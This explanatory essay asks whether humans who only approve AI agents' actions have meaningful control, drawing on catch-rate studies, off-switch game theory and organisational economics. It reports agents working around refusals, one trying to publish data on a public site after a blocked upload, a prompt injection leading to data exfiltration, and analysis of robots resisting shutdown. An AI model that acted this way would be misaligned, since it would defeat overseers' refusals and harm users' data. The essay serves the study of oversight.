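# Whether approval-only human oversight of AI actions provides meaningful control

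## What is approval-only oversight, and when does a person have control?

Human oversight of an AI system means that a person monitors what the system does and can intervene. A common arrangement is for the person to approve the system's actions. In approval-only oversight, the weak form of this arrangement, the person can agree to actions but has no effective, independent way to disagree or stop them. Whether that person has any control depends both on whether they are allowed to refuse and on whether they would notice when to refuse.

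In a typical case, a programmer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding assistant, to find out why a program will not start. The assistant needs to read a settings file, so it shows the programmer a command and waits for approval. The programmer glances at the command and clicks "approve", and it runs. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this as the product's default behaviour and acknowledges that it meant a lot of clicking. In August 2026 the company announced a new default, an "auto mode" that lets the assistant skip such requests, as a developer noted in scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*. Users can still choose to review every action.

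Claude Code is an AI agent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) uses that term for a compound software system that contains one or more AI models and takes actions in an environment. The message on the screen is an approval prompt, a request by an AI system for permission to take one specific action. The programmer is the overseer, the person whose task is to check what the system proposes or does. Here the overseer is also the user who wants the job finished, and the two roles are awkward to combine.

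Engineers say that a human is "in the loop" when the system acts only after approval, and "on the loop" when the system acts unless someone stops it. The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, similarly defines an application with a human in the loop as one that cannot complete any task without human operation or confirmation. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) also applies the phrase to people who give feedback or label data, and traces it to separate origins in aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning. The related phrase "meaningful human control" came from the debate on autonomous weapons.

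### Four arrangements under one name

Some overseers can comment, sign or sit on a committee but have no power to refuse or stop the system. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the group could not change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

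In other cases the overseer can refuse, but the system asks again until it gets a yes, asks someone else, or goes ahead when a time limit runs out. A veto is a binding refusal, which means the action does not happen by any route unless someone with authority lifts the veto. The definition has to cover every route because agents look for ways around obstacles. Feng and colleagues imagine an agent that is writing an economics report and wants an access key for a data tool. If the user does not supply one, the agent changes its analysis so that it no longer needs the tool. It has respected the refusal in the sense that it never uses the tool, but a user who withheld the key because they objected to the analysis would find the analysis done anyway. Refusing a step is different from refusing the aim behind it, and an approval prompt usually describes only the step.

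Even a binding refusal can have bad consequences for the overseer. EDPS observes that operators may leave a system's output alone because they fear the consequences of overriding it (replacing the system's decision with their own), particularly if the system later turns out to have been right. An hour of extra paperwork or a manager's irritation at a missed deadline may be enough to deter them, even without formal punishment. A right to refuse therefore requires both a veto or an override and protection from punishment for using it in good faith. A dissent channel is a more modest provision that lets an overseer record disagreement and get an answer from someone other than the person who wants the approval.

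In the remaining arrangement, which is the hardest to recognise from outside, the overseer can stop an action by refusing it and nobody objects to the refusal, but the overseer sees only what the system shows. The developer behind scalex.dev built a game in which players judge an agent's commands. One disputed prompt concerned .zshrc, a personal settings file in which many programmers also store passwords for online services. Letting an agent read the file discloses those programmers' credentials, while the risk to others is smaller. The command is the same in both cases, so a player who sees only the command cannot tell which risk applies. The developer concluded that asking people for security judgements without the full picture is a flawed model. Mitchell and colleagues argue more generally that a human in the loop is a meaningful solution only if that person can "independently see into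 the loop". Independent review would provide this, because the reviewer, whether a person or a system, forms a view from separate evidence and does not gain from approval.

Few AI agents are approval-only in the literal sense. When an agent can't act without approval, the overseer can veto an action by not approving it. Most agent products also have a "reject" button. *Configure permissions*, in Anthropic's developer documentation, refers to users who "approve or deny" requests while the agent is running. Users can also write rules in advance that forbid particular tools, and according to Anthropic's *permission modes*, these rules apply in every mode, including the one that bypasses permission prompts. So the Ofqual kind of powerlessness comes mostly from how committees and jobs are set up. With an agent, the questions are what it does after a refusal, what the downsides of refusing are,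 and what the person knew when they clicked.

### Acting if approved, and acting unless stopped

The distinction between requiring approval and allowing a veto long predates AI agents. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles, set out ten levels of automation, from full human control to a computer that decides everything and ignores the human. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) reprints the scale. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, it gives the human a limited time to veto the action, then acts if there is no veto. At level 7, it acts and then informs the human.

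Levels 5 and 6 differ in what happens when the overseer doesn't respond, whether because they are asleep, on the telephone or still thinking. The system takes the action at level 6 but not at level 5.

Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, describe two modes of the Patriot, an American air-defence missile system. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must approve a launch ("management by consent"). In automatic mode, the operator has about fifteen seconds to reject the computer's decision ("management by exception"). Crews typically left the system in automatic. In March and April 2003, Patriot missiles shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18. The radar was known to display false targets when several batteries stood near one another, and fifteen seconds was too short to both rule out a false target and check by other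 means whether an aircraft was friendly.

The time limit was only part of the problem. Cummings and colleagues also report that the US Army admitted it had no standard for Patriot training and that operators commonly lost awareness of the aircraft they were tracking. A crew in semi-automatic mode would have had the same false targets on the screen and might well have approved the same launches, but no missile would have launched while they were still checking.

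Level 5 has that advantage only if inattentive people leave requests unanswered, but with approval prompts they often click "approve" anyway. Approval fatigue is the decline in attention to each request as requests pile up. It ends in rubber-stamping, which means approving without an examination that could have led to refusal. When someone approves by reflex, a level 5 system works almost like a level 7 system, except that the record shows a human approval. Feng and colleagues make a similar point about their own scale, which has five levels named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An observer can watch the agent and shut it off in an emergency, but cannot otherwise steer it. They argue that if an approver-level agent can start earning money on its own after one simple approval, its risks are similar to those of an observer-level agent.

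The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting organisations' in-house agents by risk, still uses a scale of this kind. It adopts the five levels of Feng and colleagues and traces them to Sheridan and Verplank. Shneiderman calls Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels "mind-limiting" because they imply that more automation must mean less human control, and he proposes measuring the two separately. An earlier refinement, by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens in 2000, is more useful for approvals. It divides a task into acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out, and gives each stage its own level. A coding agent can be at level 5 of the ten for carrying out commands while doing nearly all the acquiring and analysing by itself. Its overseer can then veto a command but depends on the agent for the earlier stages, so even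 a safe and binding refusal can be made without a sound basis for judging the command.

### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, offer the most exact account of the missing pieces. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and they hold that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions are met:

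- Causal power: the overseer can establish "a sufficient causal connection" to the relevant part of the world, above all to the risk.
- Epistemic access: the overseer has "sufficient knowledge of their decision situation", including which action would avert the risk.
- Self-control: the overseer can decide on any of the available courses of action and then follow through.
- Fitting intentions: the overseer wants to do what the role requires, which here means wanting to reduce the risk while giving other interests their due.

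The words "sufficient" and "fitting" are deliberately vague, because a stop button may be enough on a factory floor but useless in a university admissions office. Effectiveness also comes in degrees. The first three conditions together make up Sterz and colleagues' definition of moral responsibility. Under that definition, a person in an approval scheme whose signature cannot change the outcome is not morally responsible for it, even if the form assigns them responsibility.

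An overseer who cannot refuse lacks causal power and may also feel less knowledgeable. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those who had no meaningful choice felt less causally connected to the crash and less knowledgeable. These reports of feelings do not show that the participants knew less, but a person who feels both powerless and ignorant has little reason to keep paying attention.

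An overseer also lacks causal power when their refusal does not stop the action, though this is harder to see because the button exists. Sterz and colleagues call such options "pseudo-options" and give as examples a broken stop button and a workplace where people disregard the overseer's actions by default. Time limits can also remove causal power, since an overseer who has only a split second to override may be unable to press the button in time.

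They distinguish pseudo-options from options that are real but unattractive, and refusal that carries a penalty is of the second kind. An employee who would lose a bonus by halting the system can still halt it. On their account, the penalty affects the overseer's intentions. People who must file a report after each override, and who expect to have no good explanation to put in it, may let the output stand. This classification is open to objection because it treats as a defect in the overseer's motives something the employer created by penalizing refusal, and a severe enough threat would seem to affect self-control as well. Under either classification, the practical remedy is to reduce the penalty.

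An overseer whose refusal is binding and safe still lacks epistemic access if they see only what the system shows. Showing them more material only partly solves this. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 82 student answers graded by an AI system, along with a model solution, and asked them to find the errors in twenty minutes. That left about fifteen seconds an answer, roughly as long as a Patriot crew had for a missile. Many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They had the evidence but too little time to work out what it showed. Other overseers have enough time but still defer to the system because of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's output even when other available information shows it to be wrong.

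### A two-part test

The four conditions reduce to two questions about any approval step: whether the overseer would recognize a wrong action, and whether judging an action wrong would change the outcome.

Both parts depend on what would have happened in other circumstances, so a record of approvals can't establish either one. An overseer who approves 99 requests in 100 may have full control of a system that is right 99 times in 100, or may be rubber-stamping its requests.

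The catch rate is the share of harmful or wrong actions that a reviewer stops. If nothing else stops these actions, it equals *n* × *b*, where *n* is the chance that the overseer judges a wrong action to be wrong and *b* is the chance that the action then does not happen. If an overseer recognises nine wrong actions in ten, but half of those judgements do not stop the action, the catch rate is 45%. The catch rate can never exceed the smaller of the two factors, so if either is zero, raising the other does not help, whether through better training for *n* or a stronger veto for *b*. Fear lowers *b* just as a broken button does, because a frightened overseer sees the fault and approves anyway.

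Judging a reviewer requires both the catch rate and the false alarm rate, which is the share of good actions the reviewer wrongly stops. Someone who refuses everything has a perfect catch rate, but also has a false alarm rate of 100% and makes the system useless.

The two factors need different evidence. An investigator can estimate *b* by pressing "deny" and watching what the system does next, and by finding out what happened to the people who pressed it before. Estimating *n* requires actions that the investigator already knows are wrong, which usually means planting them. Anthropic did this in a test with 1,053 paid testers, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog in August 2026. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it.

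## How much can an approval change what the system does?

An overseer's answer can affect what a system does only if the overseer could have given a different one. In information theory, the mathematics of communication, the information in a message depends on how many different messages the sender could have chosen. A choice between two messages carries at most one bit. When only one message is possible, it carries no information, so a form whose only box is marked "approved" gives the system none.

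*Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) uses the same arithmetic to measure control. It defines an agent's empowerment as the largest amount of information that can flow from its actions to what it later perceives. An agent with zero empowerment has no influence on the world it can perceive. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) applies a version of this measure to a person working with an AI system. The person's influence in bits cannot exceed the number of steps times the base-2 logarithm of the number of available actions. Someone who answers 100 approval prompts with yes or no can therefore exert at most 100 bits of influence, and someone who can only say yes exerts none.

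A second button raises this limit on the overseer's influence but doesn't guarantee any influence. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that people who behave the same way whatever they want convey nothing about what they want. An overseer who approves everything out of habit is in this position. Extra options can also be worthless. An interface that gives a person broad influence over details irrelevant to their goals can score higher for empowerment than one that lets them achieve every goal. An agent that asks about every file name but not about emailing the customers would be such an interface.

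The cybernetician W. Ross Ashby described a related limit on a regulator's ability to keep a system steady. *The Law of Requisite Variety* explains that a regulator that responds in the same way to two different disturbances gets two different results. An overseer who approves both a routine file read and the deletion of a customer database has regulated neither. Approving the first and rejecting the second is enough if doing nothing is acceptable. But the overseer of a self-driving car halfway across a junction may need to replace the proposed action with another, which requires an override as well as a veto.

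### Refusals that do not bind

Suppose that the overseer can refuse but the system may ask again. If the overseer approves each request with chance *a*, and the system may ask *k* times, the action fails only if the overseer refuses every time, which has chance (1 − *a*)^*k*. The action therefore passes with chance

1 − (1 − *a*)^*k*.

With *a* = 0.5 and three requests, the probability of at least one approval is 1 − 0.125, or 87.5%, so an overseer who is equally likely to approve or reject each request will usually let the action through. Even a strict overseer, who approves only one request in ten, lets the action through 65% of the time if the system can ask ten times.

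The formula assumes that the overseer decides afresh each time. An overseer who remembers the earlier refusal and sticks to it is much harder to wear down. Fatigue has the opposite effect. If it raises the chance of approval from 50% on the first request to 60% on the second and 70% on the third, at least one of the three is approved 94% of the time. Asking three different people who don't know about each other comes closest to the formula.

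Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes what happens after a refusal when an automated classifier reviews an agent's actions. The agent usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approvals. The agent's alternative is not always safer, though. When an upload to an internal drive failed at Anthropic, the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, and the classifier blocked the attempt. "Hard denies" are closer to a veto. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to outside destinations, so a user who wants to send them must leave auto mode or run the command personally.

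### What a veto is worth

Let *U* be the value of an action to the people the overseer protects. It is positive for a good action, negative for a harmful one and zero if nothing happens. Without review, the two policies are to let every action run, which is worth the average value E[*U*], or to switch the system off, which is worth 0. The better policy is worth max(E[*U*], 0).

Now add an overseer who knows *U* for each action and has a veto. Good actions go ahead and keep their value, while harmful ones become zeros, so an action is worth E[max(*U*, 0)] on average. The value of the veto is the difference:

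E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0).

This value is never negative. If the system is worth running without review, the formula gives the average harm that the veto prevents. If the system is too dangerous to run without review, the formula gives the average benefit that the veto makes it safe to obtain. The value is zero if every action is good or every action is bad, because allowing all actions or blocking all actions would then work just as well.

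In an example with 1,000 proposed actions, 990 would gain 1 each and 10 would lose 200 each. In the last two rows below, the overseer has a false alarm rate of 3% and so approves about 960 of the good actions.

| Policy | Gains kept | Losses suffered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 990 | 2,000 | −1,010 |
| Block everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Perfect veto | 990 | 0 | +990 |
| Review with a 15% catch rate | 960 | 1,700 | about −740 |
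| Review with a 90% catch rate | 960 | 200 | about +760 |

The reviewer who catches 15% does about 270 better than approving everything, so a company that compared its results with and without review would conclude that review was working. However, the company would do better to switch the agent off. Review beats switching it off only when the losses that slip through are smaller than the roughly 960 in gains that survive review. That requires a catch rate of about 52%, and the testers in Anthropic's planted-command experiment caught 13.6%.

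The catch rate a reviewer needs depends on how much each harmful action loses. If the loss is 50 instead of 200, the agent is worth running without review, and adding a reviewer with the same false alarm rate improves the result if the reviewer catches at least 6% of harmful actions. If the loss is 2,000, the reviewer must catch about 95% for the agent to be worth running. A catch rate therefore means little without an estimate of how bad the missed actions are, and for rare disasters that estimate is usually the least reliable number in the calculation.

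Repeated requests lower these totals. Suppose the 90% reviewer judges each request afresh and the agent may ask three times. Nearly all the good actions now get through, but so do 27% of the harmful ones, and the total falls from about +760 to about +450. With ten attempts it falls to about −310, so the same reviewer, who looked excellent on single requests, is worse than an off switch.

### The off-switch game

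The same formula shows when a machine that could disable its off switch would have reason to leave it working. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a game in which a robot can act at once and bypass the human, announce its action and wait, or switch itself off. The robot aims to maximise value for the human but is uncertain what the human values. Acting at once is worth E[*U*] and switching off is worth 0. If the human always allows good actions and stops bad ones, waiting is worth E[max(*U*, 0)]. The robot's incentive to wait is therefore exactly the value of the veto. This incentive is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be good or bad, because a refusal is evidence that the action was bad.

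Waiting for approval helps only if the human's answer depends on the action's value. If the human allows actions at random with chance *p*, waiting is worth *p* × E[*U*], which is never more than the better of acting and switching off. In the 1,000-action example, a reviewer who blocks half of all actions at random scores −505, even with a binding veto.

Most overseers fall somewhere between perfect judgement and chance. For a robot whose beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive the incentive to wait as

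*σ*² × (how steeply approval rises with *U*) − |*μ*| × (chance that the human reverses the robot's best guess).

The first term is the benefit of consulting someone whose answers track value. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if reversals were arbitrary. As the human's judgement gets worse, approval rises less steeply with value, and the first term shrinks until waiting is no longer worthwhile. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where providing a big red off switch would be irresponsible.

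However, their model of human error favors overseers, because it assumes that people mostly err when little is at stake and that the chance of a mistake falls rapidly as the potential loss grows. At a moderate noise level (1 on the scale of the example above), such a person would refuse 27% of the actions worth +1, let through practically none of those worth −200, and finish with about +720. Overseers who miss dangerous commands show the opposite pattern, with few false alarms and many harmful misses, because they do not see that the stakes are high.

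Researchers also disagree about how a robot should respond to an unreliable human. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) shows that a robot which acts on its best estimate of the human's preferences can outperform a blindly obedient one when the human is not perfectly rational. The drawback, which *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) confirms, is that a robot has less incentive to allow a shutdown when it is too certain of what the human wants and aware that the human is irrational. The argument for disobedience depends on the robot's model being right, and *Should Robots be Obedient?* also finds that a robot whose model omits something the human cares about obeys less than it should. That is a good reason to enforce a veto from outside the system rather than let it depend on the system's estimate of the overseer.

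### Formal authority without information

In the off-switch game, the human knows what the action is worth, but in organisations the person entitled to decide often knows less than the person making the proposal. The economics paper *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Its model shows how one person can hold formal authority while another holds real authority, even when nobody breaks a rule or makes a mistake.

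A superior and a subordinate must choose one project or none. There are at least three projects, which look identical until someone investigates, and for each person at least one would be very damaging. Both investigate, and each learns either what every project is worth or nothing. More effort makes learning more likely. The subordinate then proposes a project, and the superior may overrule it.

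A superior who has learned the projects' values picks the best one, worth 100, say. An uninformed superior can do nothing, which is worth 0, or pick a project at random, which is worse than doing nothing because it risks choosing the damaging one. The superior can also accept the subordinate's proposal. It is the subordinate's favourite and perhaps not the superior's, but their interests overlap, so on average it is worth something to the superior, say 60. The superior therefore accepts it. In Aghion and Tirole's phrase, a poorly informed principal "optimally rubber-stamps" the proposal, which gives the subordinate real authority without any formal authority.

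Write *B* for the value of the superior's best project, *α* for the share of it that the subordinate's favourite delivers on average, and *p* and *q* for the chances that the superior and the subordinate learn the values. Before subtracting the cost of investigating, the superior expects

*pB* + (1 − *p*)*qαB*,

and the subordinate's proposal prevails in a share (1 − *p*)*q* of cases. Suppose that the subordinate always learns the values. A superior who learns them half the time expects 80. Add more subordinates, and attention to one comes at the expense of the others, so *p* falls. At *p* = 0.1 the superior expects 64, and the subordinate's favourite goes through nine times in ten. No one has changed the superior's right to overrule.

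AI agents can take this much further than a large department could. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that approving each action becomes impossible as agents carry out longer and more complex chains of actions. It recommends human decisions at set points, chosen by risk and reversibility. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority to AI systems that support managers' decisions. A system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while the managers keep formal sign-off.

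A superior also has less reason to check a better agent. In the model, the gain from investigating is the gap between the superior's best project and the one the subordinate would have delivered anyway. When the subordinate always learns the projects' values, raising the overlap of interests from 60% to 95% cuts that gap from 40 to 5. The superior also investigates less before accepting a project that will become obsolete sooner. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) finds that employees who are poor at checking can rationally hand over more work and verify less, even without any bias, because thorough checking isn't worth the effort for them. A small difference in checking ability may be enough to move someone from verifying delegated work to not verifying it.

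In Aghion and Tirole's model, it is always best for a firm to have some overload, because subordinates who expect a busy superior to leave them alone put more effort into finding good projects. This benefit probably does not carry over to a coding agent, which has no obvious reason to work less hard when its user refuses often. An overloaded user still loses control, but without gaining the extra initiative that compensates a firm.

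An uninformed superior can sometimes use a veto to obtain information. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole add to their model a project that would lose the superior money, and assume that the superior can verify any evidence the subordinate presents. The superior can then refuse to approve anything until the subordinate rules out the loss-making project. An overseer of an AI agent could likewise reject any database command that arrives without a tested backup. This does not work if the only evidence is the agent's own assurance.

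### Known values, single decisions and honest proposals

The formula for the value of a veto assumes that the overseer knows *U*. In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, Tong (2026) gives an example in which only the machine knows it. A warehouse robot proposes to grab an item quickly from a top shelf. The grab is worth +430 on average if the shelf is sound and −840 if a bracket is failing. The robot's sensors have detected a failing bracket. The operator cannot see this and puts the chance of a hazard at 30%, so she expects 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49 and lets the robot proceed. Her veto would add 252 on average if she knew the state of the shelf, but it adds nothing without that knowledge because she would never use it.

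The operator would stop the robot if she thought the chance of a hazard was above about 34%, so a fairly weak warning would be enough. Tong's solution is to use the request itself as the warning. If the robot asks only when it has detected a hazard, and the operator knows this, she halts the grab whenever it asks. An agent that asks before every command cannot warn her this way, because its requests look the same whether or not it has found a problem.

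More deference can lead to worse outcomes when the human and the assistant each hold part of the information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which an assistant has obtained code to delete some files. Only the human knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the assistant knows which of the two the code suits. Suitable code is worth +3 on the old system and +5 on the new one. Unsuitable code is worth −5 on the old system, where it crashes the computer, and −1 on the new one. If the assistant always asks, the human's best policy is to refuse on the old system and approve on the new one, for an average of 1. If the assistant runs old-system code without asking and asks only about new-system code, the average rises to 1.75.

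That result depends on how little the prompt reveals, so it is not a general argument against approval. If the assistant could tell the human which system the code suits, the human would approve only the matching pairs, and the average would be 2, the best of the three. Garber and colleagues prove that if the assistant can communicate everything it has observed, the human can safely have the final decision. They also prove that asking has no benefit when the human has no information that the assistant lacks. Both theorems assume that the human and the assistant have the same goal and that asking has no downside.

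Oversight is also rarely a single decision. *The Oversight Game*, by Overman and Bayati (2025), extends the off-switch game to a long series of decisions. At each step the agent either acts or asks, and the human can intervene only if it asks. The paper proves that, under certain conditions on the two sides' incentives, an agent that benefits from acting more autonomously does not make the human worse off by doing so. It presents these conditions as specifications for a designer to meet, and does not assume that they hold naturally. In a simulated grid with patches of lava, the two sides learned to cooperate and the agent stopped entering the lava. The simulated overseer knew nothing about the agent's task and picked a random move that avoided immediate danger. An overseer that can recognise danger can therefore prevent harm without knowing the best action, although a bad line of code is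 harder to recognise than lava.

Aghion and Tirole suggest that a human superior who deals with many subordinates can build a reputation for intervening only in important matters. Such a superior approves most proposals without losing control.

Dishonest proposals are a harder problem. The robot in the off-switch game does exactly what it announced. If an agent's description is false or leaves out the harmful part, the overseer's judgment of the description may be unrelated to the value of the action. In that case, the veto works no better than random refusal. Aghion and Tirole find that a subordinate whose interests differ sharply from the superior's will withhold information that would make the superior's investigation easier, because an informed superior would overrule the proposal. A strong veto can therefore reduce the information the superior needs to use it well.

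### What approval does without a veto

An overseer who can only approve may still be able to choose when to approve. If the system waits indefinitely for approval, the overseer can block an action by not responding. If the system proceeds without approval after an hour, the overseer can delay the action by up to an hour. That may be long enough for someone who can stop the action to hear about it, or for a mistake in the request to become obvious. Delay helps only if something can happen in the meantime, and it also holds up good actions.

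Approval leaves a record of who saw the request and when, which can help an investigator reconstruct an accident and change the rules for later actions. But the record is poor evidence that the actions were good. The *Singapore Consensus* recommends relaxing approval requirements for agents that demonstrate reliability, but a company that counted automatic approvals as evidence of reliability would be loosening its controls without evidence that the agent is reliable.

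The signature also identifies someone to hold responsible. If that person has a real veto, the prospect of blame can improve decisions by making them review more carefully. Without a veto, the signature mostly shifts blame onto them. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), a framework for research teams that include AI systems, treats approval as substantive only if the person can inspect the evidence and objections, request further checks, and actually override or escalate. Otherwise, the person may have to answer for outcomes they could not meaningfully control. Aghion and Tirole describe a growing view among legal specialists that liability should take account of real authority as well as formal authority. On this view, directors who supervise fewer activities should bear more liability because they can know more about each one. By that standard, an employee who signs off hundreds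 of an agent's actions a day should bear less responsibility for each one than they would if only formal authority counted.

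## Do people check what AI agents ask them to approve?

Users of coding agents can normally block an action by refusing to approve it, and Anthropic's planted-command experiment measured how well people use that power. Anthropic hired the 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They knew that it was a coding study and that they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. They used Claude Code in an environment built for the study, so none of the code was theirs. In each session, a dangerous command replaced the text of one approval prompt. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

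The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The automated classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier stopped 800 commands that a person had approved, while people stopped only 6 that the classifier had allowed.

| | Classifier stopped it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
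| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If every command had needed approval from both the person and the classifier, they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. The classifier alone caught 89.0% and the person alone caught 13.6%, so adding the person to the classifier raises the catch rate by 0.6 percentage points.

The person adds so little partly because testers caught few commands overall, and partly because they were less likely to catch the ones the classifier allowed. They stopped about 15% of the commands that the classifier also stopped, but only 5% of those it allowed. Had their catches been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have stopped about 16 of the 116 commands it allowed, instead of 6. The commands the classifier allowed apparently tended to look harmless to people, which is a problem for any arrangement where a person approves whatever an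 automated filter lets through.

The testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue is the obvious explanation, but Anthropic does not report whether the dangerous prompt came at a random point. If it did not, some of the drop may reflect differences between testers, since those who approve everything at a glance reach the fiftieth prompt sooner than those who read each one.

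### How far to trust the 13.6%

With this many testers, sampling error is only about two percentage points either way. The larger doubts concern the setting and the sponsor.

A programmer whose own database is at risk has more reason to read a command than a tester in a throwaway environment. Some testers may also have seen the danger and approved anyway because nothing there seemed worth protecting. The vendor recorded only whether testers approved, so its data can't distinguish those who saw the danger from those who missed it. Both points suggest the study underestimates how often programmers would catch a command that threatened their own data.

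The choice of commands may have had the opposite effect, because real mistakes are often less obvious. In an example Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches" and the agent starts deleting branches on the remote server, although the user may have meant only the local ones. A prompt to approve that command would look like what the user had asked for.

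The classifier's 89% also comes from tests on clearly dangerous commands. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, and it missed 17% of them. Some of these were included because an employee had refused them at the time, so people working on their own projects do sometimes catch an agent's mistakes.

Anthropic also gains when its agent stops less often, and it published these results to announce that auto mode would become the default. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a company article about customers, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. Anthropic also says that users at business customers that adopted auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase). The company gives no false alarm rate for the testers,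 so readers can't tell how many good commands they refused.

Even so, a reject button is not enough. Every tester had one, but the catch rate was low and the decline still occurred.

### Experiments outside the company

Independent researchers have found higher catch rates, but in easier conditions. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 unpaid volunteers to approve or deny an agent's requests. Each made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests, using one of four displays. The most basic display briefly described the action. A fuller one added the action's exact details, the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done so far.

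Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people from outside the software industry as they supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email and travel. The tasks required 11 of the assistant's 18 actions. The other 7 were overreach, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading the user's private messages. One group decided on every action. A second group decided only on the 10 that an AI model had flagged, which included all 7 cases of overreach.

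| Arrangement | Reviewers | Bad requests among those shown | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: planted command | 1,053 | one per session | 13.6% | not reported |
| Hossain and colleagues: basic prompt | 20 | 50% | 45.0% | 8.3% |
| Hossain and colleagues: full log | 20 | 50% | 67.5% | 12.5% |
| Yan: every action | 34 | 39% | 59.6% | 5.9% |
| Yan: actions picked by a model | 44 | 70% | 53.9% | 3.1% |

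In both independent experiments, participants only had to review requests. Sessions were short, and bad requests were so common that anyone paying attention would soon expect another. Anthropic's testers had a coding task to finish and saw one dangerous command among possibly dozens of ordinary ones, which is closer to how people use these agents. The independent results therefore probably better reflect what people can catch when they are focused on reviewing, and even then participants let through between a third and just over half of the bad requests.

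Some of those approvals were reasonable. In Yan's experiment, 30 of the 34 people who decided on everything let the assistant telephone the airport to confirm a flight. Nobody had asked for the call, but it seems harmless. Without that item, the group's catch rate rises to about 68%. The remaining approvals are harder to excuse. Twelve of the 34 let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet, and 12 let it read private messages.

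Showing people fewer requests did not help them catch more overreach in this experiment. The group that saw ten requests caught slightly less than the group that saw eighteen, though the difference could be due to chance. A third group wrote standing rules in advance and mostly chose to have the assistant ask them each time. When it asked, they approved two-thirds of the overreach. All three groups reported high control, including the rule-writers, who blocked the least overreach.

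Hossain and colleagues show that people can approve unsafe requests even when they are paying attention. In their leading example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, and it then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so an attentive person who sees only the request would see no reason to refuse it. Reviewers approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests with the basic prompt and 39 of 120 with the full log, which contains the missing evidence. But their median decision took 39 seconds with the log instead of 16, and at that pace a hundred prompts would take more than an hour.

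People also have trouble checking agents that operate a web browser. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, gave twelve employees of a large technology firm three tasks to run at once on Magentic-UI, an agent that lets its user edit the plan, take over the browser and approve irreversible actions. Of the 31 attempts that did not run out of time or hit technical faults, 16 ended in a wrong result. One participant, ordering a pizza with two side dishes, believed the agent's log, which recorded three items in the basket, although the browser showed only two.

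The best evidence in favour of supervision comes from *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), an experiment using websites with manipulative designs, such as a pre-ticked consent box. Twenty-two people did eight tasks alone and eight while watching recordings of Operator, OpenAI's web agent, which they could stop. In 14 of the 16 tasks, supervised runs avoided the manipulation at least as often as people working alone. With the pre-ticked box, avoidance rose from 33% to 80%.

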